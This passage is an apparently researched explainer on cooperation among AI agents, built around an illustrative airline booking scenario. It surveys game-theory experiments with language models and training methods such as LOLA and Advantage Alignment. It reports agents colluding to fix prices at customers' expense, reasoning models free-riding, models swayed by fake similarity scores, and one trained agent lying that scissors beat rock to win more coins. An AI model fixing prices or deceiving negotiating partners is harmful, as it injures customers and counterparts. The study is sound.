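
1. Every model starts with an equal share of the population.
2. Each model's payoff is its average against the current mix of models.
3. Models with higher payoffs gain a larger share, and the others shrink.
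4. The calculation repeats these steps 1,000 times.

The models themselves do not learn anything, and only their shares change.

With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperated, nearly disappeared. With a mechanism, the score rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracts. Models that exploited others did well at first but did worse as the mix of models changed. In the common pool with contracts, for instance, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest.

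These near-perfect scores apply to a market in which owners notice poor results and switch agents. Scores should be closer to the original averages on a platform that has just opened, or one whose users keep whatever agent came with their software. The researchers could not run the calculation for reputation, because each score there comes from a changing mix of partners, so it is unclear whether selection would improve reputation too.

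### Earlier models that cooperated more readily

*CoopEval*'s finding that recent models refuse to cooperate by default seems to contradict much of the earlier research. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still calls language models "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma.

Some of that reputation comes from *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), which had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30 percent of the time. But Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated.

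Fontana and colleagues asked the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, but cooperating could never earn a model more, because the opponents' choices did not depend on what it did. Some of the cooperation was therefore probably a mistake. Within about ten rounds, Llama 2 stopped cooperating with an opponent that always defected. When the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually started cooperating again, and did so fully after round 50. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

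Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, tested whether agents would cooperate without being told to, mostly using one version of GPT-4. In a pricing game, two agents sold the same product for up to 1,200 rounds. The competitive price was 6, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 8. The agents settled at about 7 without communication, but when they could talk, they agreed on prices and ended up near 8. In a simulated evacuation of 100 agents from a room with three exits, about 92 had escaped after 30 rounds when they could talk, compared with 88 when they could not.

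In *Robot teamups*, the University at Buffalo's January 2025 article about this work, Richter (2025) wrote that the assistants showed "an innate ability" to discover the advantages of cooperation. In the pricing game, this meant fixing prices at the customers' expense. The result is also more consistent with *CoopEval* than it first appears, because the two sellers met hundreds of times and could punish a price cut. The *CoopEval* scores for repetition show that newer models also cooperate when they keep the same partner.

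Small, older models still cooperate too much in recent tests. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with five open models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several of the models did so more than 80 percent of the time. A recent paper's results may therefore not apply to recent models.

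### Reasoning and free-riding

Some researchers blame step-by-step reasoning for the decline in cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested GPT-4o in a one-off game where four players could each contribute to a shared fund. The model contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

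They then compared models from four companies with counterparts that reason before answering. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials of a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

| Model without reasoning | Cooperated | Reasoning counterpart | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
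| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 |

The pattern is strong for OpenAI's and Google's models, but not for DeepSeek's and Anthropic's. DeepSeek-V3, which did not reason explicitly, almost always refused to cooperate, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always cooperated when it used explicit reasoning.

Refusing to contribute also lowered earnings when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds of the fund game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding (taking the benefit without contributing). But GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. An owner who compared agents only within one mixed group would pick o1, which would help to lower every group's earnings.

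*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, likewise found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, which have the same structure as the fund.

*CoopEval* does not support blaming reasoning alone, because Qwen and the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answers directly also refused to cooperate when there was no mechanism. With contracts, the direct version of Gemini scored 1.138 and the reasoning version 1.055, so good results did not require reasoning either. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that non-reasoning models have picked up the same habits because companies now train them on text that reasoning models produced.

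### What could explain the difference

Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the airlines' game, multiplied by 100. Each player starts with 100 points and can give them up so that the other receives 200. GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time in Li and Shirado's experiment but only about half the time in *CoopEval*. The payoffs cannot explain the difference, and the use of a different version of GPT-4o probably explains little of it.

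The instructions are a more likely cause. Li and Shirado described the helpful choice as giving points to "your partner" and did not tell the models what to aim for. Tewolde and colleagues used neutral labels, asked the models to get the most points and had GPT-4o reason before it chose. Any of these differences could reduce cooperation, and Li and Shirado's tests show that reasoning does so for GPT-4o. A booking agent told to maximise profit will therefore probably behave more like the models in *CoopEval*.

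The instructions don't fully explain the models' behavior, though, because Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated even when Fontana and colleagues asked them to get the most points. Newer models may be better at identifying which choice earns the most points. Researchers could separate this from the effect of wording by giving Li and Shirado's original prompts to the newer models.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, similarly argue that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward. A reasoning model should then free-ride or cooperate depending on which has the higher payoff. They cite a 2026 study by Zhu and others, in which reasoning models followed incentives more closely than chat models when agents could gain by helping strangers. The high scores for contracts and mediation fit this account, as does the models' refusal to cooperate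 when there is no mechanism. The low scores for reputation fit less well, unless the models failed to see that helping would benefit them.

The source of the older models' generosity is also uncertain. Li and Shirado suggest that companies trained it into them through human feedback, which rewards considerate answers. Downes and colleagues point to a study of Llama 3 8B in which the model cooperated more before that stage of training than after it. The study covered only one pair of models and one game, but if its result holds more widely, the generosity comes from the text that models learn from.

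Familiarity with the games might also affect how models play. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because their training text often discusses it. A model can recognise the payoffs even when the game's name is hidden. Recognition could make a model more or less cooperative, since textbooks explain both why refusing to help is rational in a single meeting and why helping can succeed in repeated ones.

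The story around a game can affect agents' behavior more than its payoffs do. Downes and colleagues told groups of four agents that they shared a regrowing stock of supplies. In one version, an agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units per period to survive for eight periods. Between 22 and 32 percent of the agents took too little and ran out, depending on the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro).

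The agents' restraint helped nobody, because the simulation always granted requests in full and no agent's requests could affect another's survival. The experiment therefore had no social dilemma and cannot measure cooperation. It suggests, however, that describing a shared resource can make recent models request less, even to their own disadvantage. Bare payoff tables, like those in *CoopEval*, may make the same models look more selfish than they would be in a realistic setting.

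In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Downes and colleagues placed LLM agents in networks copied from an experiment with people. They report that the agents reproduced how cooperation developed across the whole group but not the differences between individuals. A system that relies on the group average could therefore fail if a few real participants always refuse to cooperate.

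### Telling agents how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested another way to encourage cooperation in a single meeting. They told each model how similar its decisions were to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent.

To see why this might work, suppose both airlines' agents plan to refuse, but Air International's agent considers helping instead. It believes that GB Airlines' agent, reasoning in the same way, would make the same switch with probability s. As an illustration, say that refusing gives 1, while helping gives 2 if the other agent also helps and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 2s. Helping is then better when s is above one half. In general, s must be above c/b, the same ratio of cost to benefit that appears in the conditions for repetition and reputation.

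Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, and choosing to help does not cause the other agent to help.

Responses also varied by model. The test covered GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all except GPT-4o refused to help nearly every time, which confirms *CoopEval*'s result with several newer models. As the similarity score rose, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Qwen went from always refusing to always helping, which they reached at scores between 60 and 80 percent.

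GPT-5.4 mini refused to help even when the score was 100 percent, often because it treated the other agent's decision as independent of its own. Claude Haiku's rate of helping peaked at 70 percent, when the score was 80 percent, and fell to zero at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random whatever the score.

The researchers also calculated similarity scores from how five of the models answered existing tests. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions produced about 72 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores based on a very hard knowledge test produced almost none, because the models' answers differed too much. When the models judged similarity themselves, they often gave high ratings even to models whose answers on the knowledge test were quite different from their own.

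Kundu and colleagues rank the moral and personality scores second among the mechanisms, just above mediation, but they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, contracts, mediation and repetition all scored higher, at 0.84, 0.83 and 0.77. Even this comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different models. Similarity was much less effective in games with more than two players.

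The more serious problem is that some models acted on meaningless scores. In one test, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise, but still helped about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when it was 100 percent. A dishonest airline could exploit this by sending a made-up score and collecting the other airline's seats without releasing its own. Kundu and colleagues expect later models may examine such scores more critically. Their paper appeared in August 2026, so a designer using a newer model should repeat the random-score test before relying on similarity.

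## Building agents that are disposed to cooperate

A designer who cannot change the rules may still be able to change an agent. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research programme on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argued that AI researchers had concentrated on individual agents' intelligence and should now also work on agents' social skills, including in mixed-motive situations where agents may deceive each other or break promises. Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in a 2021 comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground".

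The programme names four capacities that cooperation depends on. The 2020 paper illustrates each of them with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding:** a car works out whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication:** a car that detects debris on the road warns the vehicles behind it.
- **Commitment:** a car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car will make room only if the first can commit to moving on and not staying in its lane.
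- **Institutions:** a navigation app suggests routes that leave drivers better off than if each chose alone, and gives them a reason to follow its suggestions.

An agent can have all these capacities and still refuse to help. If it understands its partner well, it can also tell when the partner is easy to cheat. Dafoe and colleagues warn that groups can use cooperative skills to exclude outsiders and that some of these skills are closely related to coercion. A threat, for example, needs a credible commitment just as a promise does. The designer therefore also has to decide what the agent will aim for, or how it will learn to treat others.

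### Giving weight to the other agent's payoff

The most direct method is to change the agent's goal. Suppose an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the other agent's payoff, where the designer chooses the weight λ. Helping lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, so it changes this total by λb − c. The agent helps when λ is greater than c/b. For the airlines, c is 1 and b is 2, so λ must be above one half (all the airline figures are illustrative).

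With a weight of 0.75, Air International's agent scores 3.5 by helping and 3 by refusing if GB Airlines' agent helps. If GB Airlines' agent refuses, the scores are 2.25 and 1.75. Helping is better by 0.5 in both cases. If both airlines use this weight, both agents help and each airline earns 2. Hao and colleagues' formula, which mixes a private payoff with a team payoff, is equivalent when the team payoff is the airlines' combined earnings and λ = 1 − α.

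Making an agent give weight to the other side's profits works better than instructing it to help every time. In the holiday week when releasing seats costs one airline 3 and brings the other only 2, even an agent that counts both airlines' profits equally will keep its seats, because releasing them would lower the combined profit.

If only Air International gives its agent the weight, its agent helps and GB Airlines' agent refuses, so Air International earns 0 and GB Airlines earns 3. Air International's agent still helps because it scores 2.25 by helping and 1.75 by refusing, but the airline would have earned 1 with an ordinary agent. If the agents meet only once, the owners face the same payoffs in choosing whether to install the weight as the agents do in choosing whether to help, so each owner does better by leaving it out.

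*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) measured this effect in a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two LLM agents divide some coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. The agents exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If together they claim more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. Both agents do best over time if they report their hands honestly and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins.

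When paired with their own kind, agents trained to maximise their own reward earned an average of 27.5 per round, while agents trained to maximise the sum of both rewards earned 49.9. But when the two kinds were paired with each other, the selfish agents earned 50.6 and the others earned 17.5.

The agent also has to know how much its help is worth, but the other side may exaggerate. In the holiday week, an agent with a weight of 0.75 should refuse, because 0.75 × 2 is less than the cost of 3. If GB Airlines claims the seats are worth 5, the agent calculates a benefit of 3.75 and releases them. A designer should base the weight on figures the agent can check, such as published fares.

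### Asking a language model to cooperate

The owner of an LLM agent can describe a cooperative character in its instructions. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested this on GPT-3.5 with 15 role descriptions in five groups. The altruistic roles included a selfless philanthropist, and the competitive ones a ruthless equities trader. The control group had a neutral description or none. Varying details such as the labels for the choices produced 450 simulated participants. They played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programs that always helped, always refused or copied the participant's last move. They also played a one-off game in which they decided how much money to give a partner who had no say.

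The table shows the average cooperation score in each game, from 0 to 1.

| Role | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | One-off division of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| **Cooperative** | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| **Control** | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| **Selfish** | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| **Competitive** | 0.34 | 0.03 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the altruistic roles raised cooperation by 11 percentage points and the competitive roles lowered it by 22. The cooperative roles gave the model some protection, because it helped uncooperative partners less. The altruistic roles protected it less. In those roles, the latest version of GPT-3.5 helped at least 75 percent of the time, even when its partner always refused. An owner should therefore probably ask for a cooperative agent rather than an altruistic one.

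These results may not carry over to newer models. Phelps and Russell told every participant to earn as much money as possible, which conflicts with an altruistic role, and the recent models in *CoopEval* followed a similar instruction closely. Some newer evidence suggests that character still matters. In *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, Hedrih (2026) reports on a study of three language models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation.

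Another approach is to ask an agent to consider what would happen if everybody acted as it does. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulation where five LLM agents share a resource, such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses. When the lake is full, each agent can take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock.

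Most of the models used up the resource within two months. GPT-4o did best, but made the resource last the full 12 months in only 53.3 percent of runs. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this addition, the resource lasted 4 months longer on average, and each agent collected an average of 29 more units, out of a possible 120.

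The agents may have improved because the added sentence gave them the sustainable amount, which many of them could not work out for themselves, and morality may have had little to do with it. Even a selfish agent would want to avoid a collapse in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one group of agents the number and ask another group the moral question without it.

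Economists have a formula for an agent, *homo moralis*, that considers what would happen if everybody acted as it does. The agent gives weight κ to the payoff it would get if the other agent copied its choice, and 1 − κ to the payoff it actually expects. In the airline example, helping changes the agent's score by κb − c, so it helps when κ is above c/b, the same threshold as for λ. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used the formula to calculate choices in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, using examples or rewards.

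### Training a moral rule into a model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a small model, Gemma2-2b, through trial and error in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0. The researchers compared several rewards, including these:

- The selfish reward was the model's own payoff.
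- The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The norm-based reward was a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent that had cooperated in the previous round.

Against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, the model with the selfish reward learned to defect, although steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points per round instead of 1. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation, and the model with the norm-based reward learned to almost never defect against a cooperator. A model switched from the selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training later played much like those that had received only moral rewards.

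They then tested the models in four other games, with new labels for the actions. The model with the norm-based reward still almost never defected against a cooperator, and it mostly defected against a defector. The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated, even in a game where the players needed to defect to get the highest total. It had learned to cooperate by habit rather than to pursue the highest total, which was what it had been rewarded for. A booking agent with the same habit would release its seats in the holiday week and leave the airlines worse off overall.

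The learning was shallow in another way. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels from training, the model's behaviour changed, because it had attached a fixed meaning to each label. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. An owner who trains an agent this way should test it in situations where the cooperative action has a different name and where helping does harm.

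### Why ordinary learners end up refusing

Tennant and colleagues wrote their moral rewards by hand. Other researchers have looked for learning methods that lead selfish agents to cooperate. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward, usually doesn't make them cooperate.

Suppose the two booking agents meet many times and start by choosing at random whether to help. At first, GB Airlines' agent helps about half the time, whatever Air International's agent did before. Air International's agent therefore earns 1 more in each round that it refuses, so it learns to refuse more often, and GB Airlines' agent learns the same. Once both nearly always refuse, an agent that tries helping loses 1 and gets nothing back, so neither learns to help again. Each agent would gain from teaching the other to return favours, but its learning method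 treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes the other agent's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how each agent plays, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected total payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ will stay the same. A LOLA agent does the following:

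1. It predicts the other agent's next learning step, Δθ₂, by assuming that the other will adjust θ₂ in the direction that raises V₂.
2. It estimates its own payoff after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. It adjusts θ₁ to raise this payoff, taking into account that its own play affects Δθ₂.

For small steps, the payoff in the second step is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁, where ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the other agent's play affect agent 1's payoff. The added term is positive when the other agent's next learning step benefits agent 1. If Air International's agent helps only after receiving help, GB Airlines' agent can earn more by helping, so its next learning step will move it toward helping. LOLA includes this future benefit when it updates Air International's agent.

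In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended up refusing to cooperate with each other, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, who had not programmed the strategy into the agents.

LOLA's main weakness is its assumption that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempt to shape it. LOLA is also impractical for language models, because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

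### A weight that depends on experience

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. The method uses each action's "advantage" for an agent, meaning how much better the agent can expect to do after that action than it would on average in the same situation. Ordinary learning makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent itself, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ with

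A₁ + λA₂, where λ = βγ × (the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting less).

A₂ is the action's advantage for the other agent, β sets how strong the effect is, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. The formula resembles the goal with a fixed weight on the other agent's payoff, except that λ now rises when the agent has been doing well and becomes negative when it has been doing badly. The table shows how the added term affects an action's probability.

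| | Action benefits the other agent | Action harms the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has recently done well** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Agent has recently done badly** | Less likely | More likely |

Agents trained this way also learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues then tried a harder problem, in which seven agents harvest apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent harvested alongside two agents that took as many apples as they could. The copies scored an average of 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0. This was the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower.

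Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games tested. In Trust-and-Split, the models honestly told each other which hand they held and then each claimed all the coins, so better communication would not have helped.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 per round against itself, compared with 27.5 for selfish agents. Against a selfish agent, it earned 26.2 and its opponent earned 30.0. The gap was much larger for agents that maximised the sum of both agents' earnings, which earned 17.5 against a selfish agent's 50.6. The Advantage Alignment model was not entirely fair to these sum-maximising agents, earning 44.9 to their 37.1 when they kept cooperating whatever it did.

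The researchers also trained new selfish agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they ran with little reasoning, the new agent learned to exploit its opponent. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against an opponent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent earned the most by cooperating, and it learned to do so.

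The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. An agent also needs the other agent's advantages during training, though not afterward, and a competitor is unlikely to share them. An owner can avoid this problem by training an agent against copies and earlier versions of itself, as Piche and colleagues did.

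*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) removes the need to assume how the other agent learns. It trains agents against many different partners, so they learn to infer a new partner's behavior and adapt to it during the game. An agent that adapts can be extorted, because a partner can reward it only when it accepts a worse share. When both agents adapt, each tries to extort the other, and this pressure leads them to cooperate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to investment policy, using a version of the formula that adds up the advantages of all the other agents.

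### What if other owners build selfish agents?

The main objection to all these methods is that no designer controls every agent in an open system. When airlines' agents meet a new partner each time, refusing still earns 1 more than helping, no matter how many helpers a platform has. If owners copy whichever agent earns more, the helpers will disappear.

Even one selfish agent can do considerable damage. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share a resource for three months and then added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit. The percentage of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53.3 to 33.3, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 to 34.8 units. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no way to force it to do so.

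One reply is to build agents that help only those who help them. Suppose an agent meets a partner that always refuses to help, for an average of five rounds. An unconditional helper earns 0 in total. An agent that plays tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first round and then refuses too, so it earns 4, 1 less than another refuser would. With a partner that also plays tit-for-tat, it earns 10. Tennant and colleagues' norm-based training and Advantage Alignment both produce agents of roughly this kind. Some models behave this way without special training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet adjusted strongly to opponents that always defected, whereas DeepSeek-R1 defected in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its opponent did.

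Conditional help has the same limits as repetition and reputation. Agents that meet once as strangers, or that can change their names, need rules as well as a cooperative disposition.

Rules and dispositions can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose both airlines' agents have a weight λ of 0.25, which is too small to make them help in a single meeting. Under a contract in which a refuser pays a helper, the payment only has to exceed (c − λb)/(1 − λ), or about 0.67, instead of 1. If the agents meet repeatedly and permanently stop helping after any refusal, the chance of another round only has to be at least about 29 percent, instead of 50 percent.

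A larger weight can make an agent easier to exploit. An agent with a weight of 0.75 would rather help a refuser than punish it, so its threat to refuse forever is not credible. A selfish partner that knows this can keep taking its seats. With a weight of 0.25, refusing a refuser is still the agent's best choice, so the threat is credible.

A platform that admits strangers also can't assume that they give any weight to other agents' payoffs. If it set the payment at 0.8, a selfish agent would still refuse to help, earning 2.2 and leaving the helper with 0.8. The platform should therefore set the payment above 1, as if every agent were selfish. The agents' dispositions can then make up for imperfect enforcement. If a court can prove only half of all refusals, a payment of 1.5 costs a refuser 0.75 on average. That is too little to deter a selfish agent, but enough for two agents with a weight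 of 0.25 to keep helping each other.

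## Reaching an agreement and dividing the gain

Two agents that would both gain from cooperating still have to agree on the terms, and they can fail to do so even when many terms would suit them both. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, a deal is a combination of actions the agents promise to carry out. Each agent proposes a set of deals, and they look for one that appears in both sets. An agent hoping for better terms may leave out deals it would have accepted. If both agents do this, the sets may not overlap.

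### Which deals both sides can accept

A deal should give each agent at least its fallback, or that agent will refuse. It should also allow no Pareto improvement, or the agents would be wasting value.

Suppose the two airlines can earn 10 together from the route between Paris and Edinburgh. Without a deal, Air International earns 2 and GB Airlines earns 4 (all the airline figures in this section are illustrative). They can agree on any split that gives Air International between 2 and 6. Every such split uses the full 10, so moving from one to another makes one airline worse off. The two tests therefore support making a deal but don't determine which split the agents should choose.

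### Rules that make lying unprofitable

Rosenschein later worked with Gilad Zlotkin on rules for negotiation between agents from different companies. They imagined the companies meeting to choose the rules before building their agents. A company has good reason to prefer rules that give no advantage to lying. Its engineers can then spend less effort guessing what other agents are hiding, and the agents can use true information to look for the best deal.

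In one of their examples, two postmen deliver letters along a circular road and return to the post office. Say the road is 8 miles long. The first postman has letters for two houses, one 1 mile away in one direction and the other 3 miles away in the other. The second has a letter for a house on the far side, 4 miles away. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 miles, but either could deliver all three letters in one trip round the road. If both tell the truth, they toss a coin to decide who goes, and each walks 4 miles on average.

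If the first postman hides the letter for the nearest house, he seems to need only 6 miles to deliver his other letter, so he can refuse to walk 8. The only deal left is for the second postman to take both visible letters, and he walks no farther than he would alone. The first postman then delivers the hidden letter and walks only 2 miles.

This advantage disappears if the postmen always draw lots for the whole job, with the odds set so that both expect to save the same distance. After the lie, the first postman has a 3/8 chance of going all the way round, and each appears to save 3 miles on average. But the first postman still has to deliver his hidden letter when the other one goes, so he walks an average of 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 miles, rather than the 4 he would have averaged by telling the truth.

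Drawing lots does not prevent every lie. A postman can also invent a letter and quickly write it if the other postman asks for it. All these lies become unprofitable if an extra task never requires more effort or money from an agent that already has more to do. Sending faxes meets this condition when an office pays once for each city it connects to, but delivery rounds don't always meet it.

Auctions can discourage lying in another way. Suppose a phone collects bids from three companies to carry a call, and the lowest prices they could accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the caller pays the lowest bidder what it bid, the first company may risk bidding 21 cents and lose the call to a company with higher costs. If the caller instead pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, a company's own bid affects only whether it wins, so the first company does best by bidding 18. The caller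 then pays 20 cents a minute, two cents more than the winner's minimum, to give companies a reason to bid honestly.

### Dividing 10 when the fallbacks are 2 and 4

The best-known rule for dividing a gain is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It chooses the deal with the largest Nash product, meaning one agent's gain over its fallback multiplied by the other's. If Air International gets x, GB Airlines gets 10 − x, and the product is

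(x − 2) × (10 − x − 4) = (x − 2)(6 − x).

The product is zero when x is 2 or 6, because one airline then gains nothing. It is largest halfway between, when x is 4. Air International therefore gets 4 and GB Airlines gets 6, so each gets 2 more than it would earn alone. The table compares this split with the results of two other rules.

| Rule | Air International | GB Airlines | Gains over fallback | Nash product |
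|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash bargaining solution** | 4 | 6 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| **Equal split** | 5 | 5 | 3 and 1 | 3 |
| **In proportion to fallbacks** | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 and 2.7 | 3.6 |

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. It leaves no Pareto improvement, and it treats agents alike if their positions are alike. It gives the same deal whatever units and zero point each agent uses to measure its payoffs. Finally, removing options that the agents would not have chosen does not change the deal.

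A proportional split fails the condition about zero points. Suppose every figure for each airline also includes 10 earned from an unrelated business. The fallbacks become 12 and 14, and the total becomes 30. A proportional split then gives Air International about 3.8 from the route instead of 3.3, although nothing about the route has changed.

An equal split is simple, and each airline can calculate it without knowing what the other could earn alone. But if GB Airlines could earn 5.5 alone, it would refuse 5, and the airlines would lose a deal that could have benefited both.

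*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists several alternatives to the Nash solution. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets the gains in proportion to the most that each agent could have gained. Both also give the airlines 4 and 6, because money can pass freely between them and each could gain at most 4. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the total, doesn't favour any split because they all add up to 10. One objection to the Nash solution is that an agent can end up worse off when the available payoffs increase, which cannot happen under the egalitarian rule.

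The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total according to what each agent adds to it. It takes the average over every order in which the agents could join:

- If Air International joins first, it adds 2. If it joins second, it raises the total from 4 to 10 and adds 6. Its average is 4.
- If GB Airlines joins first, it adds 4. If it joins second, it raises the total from 2 to 10 and adds 8. Its average is 6.

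With two agents and transferable gains, the Shapley value always matches the Nash solution, because both give each agent its fallback plus half of what cooperation adds. The two rules can differ in larger groups. Suppose a third airline with a fallback of zero joins the talks but adds nothing to any group's earnings. The Shapley value gives it nothing, but if all three airlines have to agree, the Nash solution gives each a gain of about 1.3. The third airline gets this share only because it can block the deal.

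### When fair rules clash

Suppose Air International's agent insists on an equal split and refuses anything below 5, while GB Airlines' agent insists on the Nash solution and refuses anything below 6. Their demands total 11, but only 10 is available, so they end up with their fallbacks of 2 and 4. Each agent can defend its rule as fair, but by disagreeing over 1, they lose the 4 that the airlines would have gained from a deal. If each agent had preferred the other's rule, they would have asked for 4 and 5 and easily reached a deal.

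Such conflicts are harder to settle when the agents can't pay each other. In one of the games that Stastny and colleagues use, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the highest total, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more. If the players let a coin toss that both can see decide between the two, they get 3 and 1.5 on average. This gives the highest Nash product (here, the two payoffs multiplied together), 4.5 compared with 4 for either Bach or Stravinsky. If two companies train their agents to follow different rules for choosing among these options, the agents may get nothing even though neither is trying to cheat.

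Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the paired agents usually cooperated.

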